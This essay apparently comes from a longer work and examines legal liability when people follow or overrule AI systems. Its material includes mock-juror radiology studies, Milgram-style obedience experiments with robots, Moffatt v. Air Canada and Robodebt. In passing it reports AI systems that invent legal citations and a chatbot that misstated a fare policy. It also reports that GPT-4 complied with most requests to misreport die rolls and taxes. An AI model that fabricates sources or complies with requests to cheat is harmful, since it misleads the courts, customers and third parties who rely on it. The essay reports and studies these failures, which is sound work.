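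In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it, and 74 of 140 (53%) did. The second figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI, so the extra reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for rejecting the AI's result.

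This may be good news for radiologists, but the patient's injury was the same in both versions. An early reading is useful if it helps the radiologist form an independent view. If hospitals adopt it mainly to impress juries, the second look could become a formality. The experiment did not cover cases where the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### From a vignette to a verdict

A vignette is a short invented case. Researchers change one detail and keep the rest the same, so they can be fairly confident that the detail caused any difference in the answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people judge the same mistake differently depending on what an AI said, but much weaker evidence of how often a real doctor would lose in court.

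In a real trial, each side calls experts, who may disagree about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. Jurors look at the scan, hear the doctor's explanation and argue with one another. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, but lawyers often dispute causation more than any other issue.

Individual answers also do not translate directly into verdicts. If 12 jurors were chosen at random from people like those in the Nature Health study, a majority would initially side with the patient about 94% of the time if the radiologist had read the scan once, and about 47% of the time if the radiologist had read it twice. Discussion could then strengthen the majority or change jurors' minds. The 22-percentage-point gap between individuals could therefore become a larger gap between juries.

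Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments are still relevant because settlements depend partly on how lawyers expect a jury to react. A hospital's lawyers may offer more money if they expect a jury to learn that the AI found the bleed. Real verdicts would be better evidence, but few malpractice cases involving medical AI have reached a verdict.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

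Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist are much easier to judge. A good recent example from tax law is Holmes's (2026) opinion in *Clinco v. Commissioner*. In a dispute over Peter Clinco's 2015 tax bill, his attorney argued that the IRS's notice was invalid because nobody had signed it in ink, and cited four cases in support.

Three of the cases the attorney cited did not exist as cited. He placed *Cacchillo v. Commissioner* on page 132 of volume 130 of the Tax Court's reports, but that page belongs to a different case on an unrelated subject. The IRS listed the doubtful citations in its answering brief, but the attorney did not explain them in his reply and listed *Cacchillo* again.

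Holmes thought AI had probably invented the cases but wasn't certain. He didn't need to be certain, because a lawyer has to check a citation wherever it came from. He decided "a bit of embarrassment" was enough for now and imposed no sanction.

Other courts have been harsher. The Journal of Accountancy describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a defence lawyer repeatedly filed false citations. A federal court in New York then entered a default judgment in February 2026, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In federal district courts, a lawyer who files a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis. Professional conduct rules also require lawyers to correct false statements of law they have made to a court, so ignoring a warning from the other side can be a separate breach.

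Holmes said in an interview that he had seen fewer than a dozen invented citations in Tax Court filings, according to the finance site Carry. This count includes only what one judge noticed in one court, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. More than three-quarters of the court's cases involve people without a lawyer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026). Holmes noted that lawyers' ethics rules don't bind these people, so the court would need another basis for sanctioning them.

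The attorney's failure is easy to condemn because looking up a case takes a minute, gives a definite answer and requires no knowledge of how the AI works. Checking whether the AI has misdescribed a real case takes longer, but reading cases is an ordinary part of an attorney's job. A doctor who gets a surprising chemotherapy recommendation from an AI often has no equivalent check. The doctor can confirm the patient's weight and test results, but can't look up whether this patient would do better on an unusual dose.

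### When refusing good advice becomes negligent

The harder cases involve an AI that is better than the professional. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It decides what to ask the patient, chooses tests and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

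Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It found the right diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

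Suppose the system and a physician with references make their mistakes independently on the difficult cases and never give the same wrong answer. These scores then suggest that when the two disagree, the system would be right about 76% of the time, the physician about 9%, and neither in the rest. On the emergency cases, the figures would be about 68% and 15%. A doctor who overruled the system with no particular reason would usually be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

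But a doctor may have a particular reason to reject the system's answer. The physicians in the study worked alone on simulated cases, whereas a hospital doctor can examine the patient and call a specialist. The doctor may also know something the system was not given, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. The physicians in the study worked without the system, so their position differs from that of a doctor who has read its answer and can say why it is wrong.

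Other research supports using such systems as a second opinion. In a study published in Science in the spring, OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians (Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026)). OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so current models may do better. However, HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible ones. That weakness matters early in a patient's care, when the doctor needs to avoid overlooking a dangerous disease.

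Whether a refusal is negligent depends partly on the legal test. If a court looks to custom, a doctor can safely ignore AI until most competent colleagues use it. A court that asks what is reasonable could find the doctor negligent sooner. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's supreme court held eye doctors liable for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a woman in her twenties and early thirties. Hardly any eye doctors routinely tested patients under 40, but the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved much of her sight. Courts rarely overrule a profession's custom like this, but a patient could make the same argument against a doctor who ignored a cheap and accurate diagnostic AI.

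It also matters whether the doctor overruled the AI or never consulted it. Microsoft's results are not enough to make a doctor negligent for failing to consult MAI-DxO. The study did not measure outcomes for real patients, and a doctor can't be at fault for not using a system that their hospital doesn't have. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Good results there would be much stronger evidence in court, particularly if other hospitals then adopted the system.

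A doctor who consults a system and then ignores a specific warning is in a weaker position. Suppose a hospital has tested an AI on its own patients, the AI flags a possible brain bleed, and a repeat scan would take ten minutes. A doctor who dismisses the flag without looking again or giving a reason is probably negligent under the existing rules. If the AI instead recommends something dangerous, such as five times the standard dose, the doctor should want good evidence before agreeing, and a cautious doctor would be easy to defend even if the recommendation later proved right.

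The doctor can often order another test or ask a colleague before following or rejecting the AI's recommendation, and this may resolve the question. The more dangerous a mistake would be, the harder it is to justify skipping this check.

### Professionals who may be blamed either way

Many doctors expect to be blamed whether they follow an AI's recommendation or reject it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist said that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Participants were also wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation, for instance when a tool flags a patient as suicidal but a conversation with the patient suggests otherwise.

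In the mock-juror studies, participants were usually harder on doctors who overruled a correct AI than on doctors who followed a mistaken one. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

Lawsuits make the problem worse because they leave out the cases where disagreement helped. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for brain bleeds and 50 of the flags are false. A radiologist correctly dismisses those 50 but also dismisses one real bleed. Only the patient with the real bleed has a reason to sue, so the jury hears about that dismissal and not the other 50. If the radiologist had accepted every flag, some stroke patients with no bleed might have gone without the t-PA they needed.

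A fair court judging a radiologist who dismissed an AI's flag would ask how often the AI's flags are false, how often competent radiologists dismiss them, and what this radiologist did before dismissing this one. The same approach protects a professional who followed a mistaken AI, as long as the system was reliable for that kind of case and the professional checked what a competent colleague would have checked.

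Professionals can make their decisions easier to judge by writing down their own view before they see the AI's, and recording their reasons if they depart from it. A note such as "AI flags bleed; same bright area on last year's scan, unchanged" gives a reason another radiologist can check. These steps will not always be enough. In the Nature Health study, slightly more than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

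## What experiments show about obeying people and machines

The warehouse worker doubted the dispatcher's instruction and carried it out anyway. Psychologists have studied this kind of obedience since the early 1960s, first with people giving the orders and later with robots and AI systems. Their experiments give some idea of how many other people would have moved the pallet, but they can't establish whether the worker has an excuse.

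### Milgram's shock experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, describes an experiment at Yale University. Forty men from the New Haven area came for what they thought was a study of memory and learning. Each was paid $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

A rigged draw made every one of them the "teacher". The "learner", an accountant working for Milgram, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The experimenter, a man in a grey technician's coat, told the teacher to test the learner on word pairs and give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, 15 volts stronger every time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the teacher felt a real one of 45 volts beforehand.

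At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four replies to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300. Five refused to go past 300, and the other nine stopped between 315 and 375. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would reach 450 volts.

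Many of the men were badly upset. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and Milgram had to halt one session when a teacher's nervous laughter turned into a violent seizure. Afterwards the men rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.4 out of 14 on average. Most continued even though they believed they were hurting someone. The warehouse worker's doubts are therefore poor evidence that the worker was likely to stop.

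Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock, well below the famous figure of 65%. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* gives the range across versions as 0% to 92.5%. The figures below come mostly from a summary in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper about chatbots.

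| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The 1963 experiment | 65% |
| A run-down office instead of Yale | about 47% |
| The learner is in the same room | about 40% |
| The experimenter leaves the room | about 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse | about 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree | about 0% |

Almost everyone went to the end when they helped with the procedure but someone else pressed the switch, according to Scientific American. These versions averaged only about 35 participants each, so the percentages are rough, but they still show that obedience depends heavily on the situation. Haslam and colleagues identified eight features that affected it, including how insistent and legitimate the experimenter was, how far away he was, and how directly the teacher harmed the learner.

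The warehouse worker is more likely to obey because moving a pallet doesn't hurt anyone directly and the neighbour is out of sight, but less likely to obey because no supervisor is standing nearby.

Researchers can no longer repeat Milgram's full procedure, for ethical reasons. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner in some of Milgram's versions first demands to be let out. About 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with about 82% in the version Burger copied. The Polish psychologists Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński used the same limit in a more recent study. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people pressed all ten switches when a professor gave the orders. All 40 men in Milgram's 1963 experiment went past 150 volts, so this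 result doesn't mean that the Polish participants were more obedient than his.

### Why people obey

By 1974 Milgram had settled on the theory that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of that person's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation "increasingly unconvincing". Milgram's own participants were distressed, which is a problem for the theory because people who felt no responsibility would have had less to be upset about.

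The psychologist Albert Bandura listed displacement of responsibility among the ways people stop their moral standards from restraining them. A person who displaces responsibility still decides what to do, but holds whoever ordered the act responsible for it. People can also do this after the event. When a worker says "the system told me to", that may be why they moved the pallet, or it may be an excuse they thought of after the fire started.

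Alex Haslam (not the Haslam who worked on *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher think both accounts portray people as too passive. They argue that people follow harmful instructions when they identify with the authority and believe in its cause, which in Milgram's laboratory was science. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* draws on their study, which randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men did not simply adopt their roles. The prisoners came to identify with one another and successfully challenged the guards, and later a committed group plotted to set up a harsher hierarchy.

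The evidence that identification also explains Milgram's results is mixed. *Shock Treatment* describes how observers read accounts of different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how much each would make people identify with the experimenter. Obedience was higher in the versions with higher estimates, but Milgram never measured identification himself. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with an online task modelled on Milgram's. In the first two studies, people continued for longer if they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science. The third study did not replicate this result.

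*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several other, more ordinary explanations, including the social cost of openly defying an authority, the surprise of landing in an unexpected role, and the tendency to carry on with something already begun. Someone who has just given a 285-volt shock, for example, has trouble explaining why 300 volts is wrong.

These theories lead to different predictions about machines. If people obey because defying someone to their face is embarrassing, a machine should have less power over them than a person would. If they obey because they believe in the cause, they might obey a machine that serves the cause just as readily. Displacement is harder to apply because an AI can't answer for anything, yet a user could still blame it or the firm that installed it.

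### Whether orders change how responsible people feel

People have a motive to say they felt no responsibility, so Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, looked for an indirect measure. People tend to judge the delay between a movement and its result as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Psychologists call this temporal binding, and many use it as a sign of how strongly a person feels in control.

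Participants worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". One key earned the agent a little money, either by taking it from the victim or, in another group, by giving the victim a painful shock. A second key did no harm. A tone followed each press after a fraction of a second, and the agent estimated the delay. In some trials the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter stood alongside and told the agent which key to press.

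Agents estimated an average of 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. The gap was about the same whether or not the agent did any harm. In a second experiment, agents also rated their responsibility, which averaged 87% for free choices and 35% under orders.

An independent group got a similar result on timing. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, ran the money version online. Their participants were never victims, so they had no reason to take revenge, and they heard recorded orders with no experimenter present. The 42 people included in the analysis estimated 348 milliseconds on average when free to choose and 370 under orders.

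But the effect does not always appear. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, found no average difference in timing among 25 people in a brain scanner, although orders still cut their ratings of their own responsibility by more than half. The researchers suggest that orders had less force because the experimenter was in another room. That can't be the whole explanation, since Akyüz and colleagues found the effect with no experimenter present at all. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 study of civilians and military cadets, reports weaker binding when people disobeyed orders than when they obeyed. This result counts against the view that obedience itself reduces the feeling of control, though the statistical evidence for the result was weak.

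Researchers also disagree about what the timing measure shows, as *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* acknowledges. Binding can occur when people only watch an action. The fall in reported responsibility is the firmer finding, even though it depends on what people are willing to admit. A court could not use either measure to establish what a particular worker felt.

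People who give orders may also feel less in control. In *Only giving orders*, a follow-up to the 2016 study, participants who ordered someone else to act showed weaker binding than participants who acted freely. If that holds outside the laboratory, a manager and a worker could each feel only partly responsible for the same act. But all these experiments used orders from people or recordings of people, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who takes orders from an AI.

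### Robots and AI systems that give instructions

Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba tested a robot's authority by asking people to do a very boring task, renaming computer files, for up to 80 minutes and urging them to continue whenever they objected. Participants were told twice that they could quit at any time. Some dealt with a human in a lab coat, and others with Nao, a small, childlike robot that a researcher secretly controlled from the next room. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% obeyed the human and 46% obeyed the robot.

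Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, also found that people were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The result was consistent across four experiments with 1,701 people in total, including one with real incentives. The researchers attribute it to people seeing less of a mind in an AI. Participants' age and general tendency to comply without dissent also affected the result.

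Grzyb, Maj and Doliński found no such gap. They had 20 people take orders from a professor and another 20 take the same orders from a robot, and 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the robot both refused at the eighth switch, and the two who defied the professor refused at the seventh and ninth. With groups this small, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction, but a gap as large as the one in Manitoba is unlikely.

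Advice can work as well from a machine as from a person. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. Most of them first read a short piece of advice, either from another person or from GPT-J, an early open language model that the researchers had trained on advice people had written. Honest reports would average 3.5. The averages among people who did not know who or what had written their advice were:

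| Advice | Average number reported |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Be honest, from the AI | 4.00 |
| Be honest, from a person | 3.92 |
| Report a higher number, from the AI | 4.59 |
| Report a higher number, from a person | 4.58 |

People were already exaggerating without any advice, and dishonest advice more than doubled the exaggeration. Advice to be honest had no measurable effect. Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice also made no difference (their average was 4.61), which is evidence against the idea that an "AI-generated" label will make users more careful.

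The participants also rated how responsibility was divided, on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). Those who knew the source of the advice gave a human adviser 27 on average and an AI 28. People therefore seem as ready to shift responsibility onto a program as onto a person, although the participants kept most of it themselves.

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would follow a rule that cost them money. Their 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents, and one vanished every second. They could press "Stop" at any time to keep what was left. The rule said to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Breaking it harmed nobody and carried no penalty. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and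 others that another participant on the same website had. Of those told it was ChatGPT, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% of those told it was a human.

The researchers had expected participants to obey the human's rule more, partly because participants felt much closer to other people on the website than to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT didn't interact with the participants, who saw only a sentence that named it. The researchers had earlier asked it 100 times whether it would impose the rule, and it had answered yes 45 times. Participants may have been obeying the instructions of a university experiment, regardless of who had supposedly chosen the rule.

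### Why machines match people in some experiments but not others

Harm to others does not explain why people obey machines less than humans in some experiments but not in others. Lanz and colleagues found that people resisted unethical instructions more often when they came from an AI than from a human, but the Polish participants were as ready to give what they believed were painful shocks for a robot as for a professor. In the Manitoba experiment, people obeyed the robot much less than the human, even though the task, renaming files, hurt nobody.

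The machine's body doesn't seem to matter much either. In later tests, the Manitoba laboratory replaced the humanoid robot with a disc-shaped one and with something resembling a computer server. The disc-shaped robot was obeyed by 38% of people and the server by 50%, while 86% again obeyed a human. In the coin experiment, ChatGPT was only a name on a screen, yet it did as well as a person.

Whether the human was in the room probably matters more. In the Manitoba experiment, refusing the human meant arguing with someone face to face, while refusing a small robot was less awkward. Participants never met the humans in the coin and die experiments, so those humans could not exert this pressure and had no advantage over a machine. Lanz and colleagues' explanation also fits, because a supervisor with a mind can be angry or disappointed.

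The Polish study may look like an exception only because its procedure stopped at 150 volts. Its professor was a real authority and still got no more obedience than the robot, but nearly everyone reached that limit, including 90% of participants under the robot, which left little room for the professor to get more. An experiment that went further might have found a difference, though no ethics committee is likely to allow it.

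People may also obey a machine because they trust whoever put it there. According to IEEE Spectrum, some of the Manitoba participants thought that the robot was malfunctioning, or saw the people in charge as the real authority. The Polish participants could assume that a university would not let a robot injure anyone. This trust is a flaw in an experiment meant to isolate the authority of machines, but it makes the results more realistic for employers, because a warehouse worker also knows that managers chose the dispatcher and presumably tested it.

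The last difference is what people gain or lose by obeying. The die advice influenced people only when it recommended something profitable, which suggests that they used it as permission. People followed the coin rule even though it cost them money, but the sum was tiny. In a workplace the pressure is usually to obey, since a worker may lose a shift by refusing but loses nothing by obeying unless there is an accident. The robots in Manitoba and Poland could not penalise refusals, so a dispatcher that does could well get more obedience than they did.

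Time pressure and a reputation for knowing better might add to this. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating a burning building in which a robot suggested escaping through a dark room with no visible exit, and most people followed the suggestion. They had less information than the warehouse worker, who could read a hazard label.

### When people tell a machine to cheat

A study in *Nature* examined the opposite arrangement, in which people give instructions to machines. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants report ten die rolls for money, either themselves or through a program. The rate of honesty depended on how they instructed the program:

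| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They did it themselves | about 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People who set the dial could get the program to lie without telling it to, and more of them cheated than people who wrote out the rules, who had to specify each false number. A second version of the experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave much the same results.

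The researchers then let people write instructions in ordinary language for a human helper and for an AI. People did not ask the AI for noticeably more cheating on the die rolls than they asked of the human, but they did ask it for slightly more in a tax game, where they intended the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that when people asked for as much cheating as possible, human helpers complied 42% of the time in the die game and 26% in the tax game, while GPT-4 complied 93% and 61% of the time. The humans refused more often even though they could earn a bonus by following their instructions.

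Newer models may refuse more often, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the study's other models are also several generations old. The researchers found that reminders could reduce the cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, was more effective than a general message about fairness and integrity.

The study is about people who set a machine's task, so it applies more to the logistics firm than to the worker. A manager who tells the dispatcher to move as many pallets per hour as possible has not asked it to put chemicals in dangerous places, but the instruction allows it to, and the manager may prefer not to find out whether it does. A specific ban on storing oxidisers near fuel would be safer than a reminder to follow good practice.

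If the firm replaced the worker who carries out the dispatcher's plan with a robot forklift, it would lose someone who might refuse. Human helpers turned down more than half of the requests for full cheating in the *Nature* study, whereas most of the men in the 1963 shock experiment obeyed the experimenter. The helpers had a clear request to lie and no one standing over them. The firm can therefore expect more resistance to a plainly wrong directive than to one that looks like routine work and comes with pressure to proceed.

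### Using the findings after an accident, or before one

These experiments can help a court judge how likely a worker was to resist a directive, but they cannot establish that the worker was entitled to obey it. Most of the men in Milgram's 1963 experiment went to 450 volts, but that did not make it right to follow orders to shock a stranger who had stopped answering. The 14 who refused showed that refusal was possible. If the standard of care were simply what most people do, nobody would ever be at fault for obeying a machine that everyone obeyed.

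Feeling less responsible does not by itself excuse a person. As Caspar and colleagues point out, most legal systems assume that healthy adults are responsible for their own actions, and defences based only on how much control a person felt remain controversial. The research might still persuade a judge to give a lighter sentence, because the case for severe punishment is weaker when a person did what most others would have done.

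The findings are more useful against a firm that says it relied on its workers to catch the dispatcher's mistakes, because the firm needs evidence that they would. The neighbour's lawyers could call a psychologist to explain that many people carry out instructions they seriously doubt, and that this has been well known since the 1960s. The psychologist should not tell the court that 46%, 64% or 90% of workers would have obeyed this dispatcher. Those figures come from experiments in which people renamed files, waited for a sign to change or pressed ten switches, tasks that don't closely resemble storing chemicals.

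In Milgram's laboratory, very few people continued when others refused or when the authorities disagreed. An employer that wants workers to resist instructions more often can start by creating similar conditions. It could let any worker phone a second person who has the power to stop a pallet, tell staff about occasions when a colleague was right to override the dispatcher, and show the hazard label on the same screen as the directive. It should also stop counting overrides against people's shifts.

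The firm can test whether these measures work in a warehouse. It could fill some drums with water, label them as oxidiser, and have the dispatcher tell each of 50 workers to store one beside drums labelled as fuel. If 40 did so, the workers would have caught the mistake only one time in five. The firm would then need to block dangerous combinations in the software, and after a real fire it could hardly say that it had expected the worker to notice.

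## Assessing the organisation that put the AI to work

The logistics firm chose the AI dispatcher, set its goal and decided what happened to staff who refused to follow it. The firm had months to consider these decisions, whereas the worker had a few seconds to judge the directive. The neighbour can claim against the firm for its own negligence or for the worker's. If the firm's AI misled a customer, the customer could also hold the firm responsible for statements the AI made in its name.

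### Choosing, instructing and supervising

A firm can be careless before any work begins. It chose badly if it bought an AI dispatcher designed for furniture and let it place chemicals. It gave bad instructions if it told the dispatcher to move as many pallets per hour as possible and gave it no list of dangerous combinations. A firm can also be careless once work has begun. It failed to supervise if a worker reported a near miss in March and nobody changed anything before the fire in June.

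American judges sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it is expected to prevent, following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If the dispatcher has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing the $1,000,000 fire, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. Under this test, the firm would be negligent not to use a software rule that costs $1,000 a year and removes the risk by keeping oxidisers away from fuel. It would not have to pay an engineer $80,000 a year to approve every placement. Firms rarely know these numbers, but a near miss is good evidence that the risk is higher than they assumed.

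### When the worker's carelessness becomes the firm's

The neighbour can skip all this if the worker was careless in the course of the job, because the firm is then vicariously liable. A rule in the staff handbook will not usually protect the firm. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. His employer had forbidden drivers to do this but was still liable, because he was doing his job, though badly. A warehouse that tells workers always to read the hazard label is in much the same position when a worker fails to read it.

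This route generally requires an employee, so the firm may escape liability if the worker was an independent contractor. If the worker came from a staffing agency, the parties may dispute which company was the employer. The route also fails if the worker was blameless, as when the dispatcher lists the oxidiser as detergent and the drums carry no warning.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

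In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though it is often quoted as the airline's own words.

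The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

The decision rests on negligent misrepresentation, a failure to take reasonable care that one's statements are accurate. Air Canada breached its own duty to Moffatt, so Rivers did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent. The case is a weak precedent because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself badly, without explaining how the chatbot worked or producing the contract terms it relied on. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully would have a stronger defence against a negligence claim.

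The warehouse's neighbour did not rely on anything the firm said, so *Moffatt* does not help establish the firm's liability for the fire. It would help if the neighbour had asked the firm's chatbot whether there were chemicals behind the fence, received a false "no", and so left valuable stock nearby.

### Whether an AI should count as the operator's agent

In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives the agent, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent may act on its behalf. For an AI, evidence of authority would include its permissions and credentials, and how the company presented it to the public.

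Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. In *AI and Liability* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, they point out that a company answers for the mistakes of its human writers and is bound by contracts its human agents sign. If it could blame faulty software instead, it would have a reason to replace people with AI just to avoid liability. They welcome a German ruling from mid-2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves.

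The proposal makes little practical difference to statements and contracts. A contract can bind a company even if nobody did anything wrong, and courts can treat the AI's message as the company's own, much as Rivers did.

It is harder to hold the organisation liable for accidents. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong committed by another, and on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reading an AI commits no wrongs. Calling the AI dispatcher an agent does not change that. Lawmakers could instead make the firm liable whenever a human who gave the same instruction would have been negligent. A human dispatcher who sent an oxidiser to the fuel bay would be negligent, so the firm would have to pay even if the worker was blameless. This would close the gap in the detergent example, but it is a new rule and should be defended as one, because it would make an operator liable even for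 accidents it took reasonable care to prevent.

Herbosch is sceptical of special regimes and argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, so existing tort law needs only targeted changes. One of the few real differences, in Herbosch's view, is that an AI's benefits may go largely to people other than those who pay for it. This is a reason to avoid a very strict rule for, say, a hospital whose AI catches infections before they spread through the town. The reason is much weaker for a warehouse firm that bought its AI dispatcher to save money.

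Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and work at great speed and scale. A firm can threaten to dismiss a careless human dispatcher, but the threat has no effect on software. This weakens the analogy with employees, and is also a reason to put the pressure on the firm, which responds to the prospect of paying damages and can restrict or switch off an AI dispatcher.

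### Committing a crime through an innocent person

Neither the dispatcher nor a deceived worker has a guilty mind, but someone using them may. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an innocent human to carry out a crime is guilty of committing it. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

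A warehouse owner who wanted the insurance money could do something similar by editing the dispatcher's records to list the oxidiser as detergent. The worker would be the innocent agent, the dispatcher would be a tool like a forged delivery note, and the owner would be guilty of arson.

The doctrine of innocent agency won't apply to most AI accidents, because it requires the person behind the scheme to have the guilty mind for the offence. A manager who only wanted pallets moved faster did not intend a fire. The doctrine also wouldn't apply if the worker understood the danger, because the worker would not be innocent, though the owner could still be guilty of encouraging the crime.

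Workplace safety law is a more realistic threat to a careless firm. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone at the firm had a guilty mind. The firm has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and saying that the dispatcher chose the bay would not be enough.

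### Robodebt

A simple program can cause harm on a large scale. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its main calculation divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The program would average the annual total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and apply that figure to every fortnight, including those when the student had truthfully reported no income. The department asked people to explain such differences. If they could not find old payslips, it treated the average as their actual income and demanded repayment.

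The institution received warnings about the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the department was claiming money people did not owe. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

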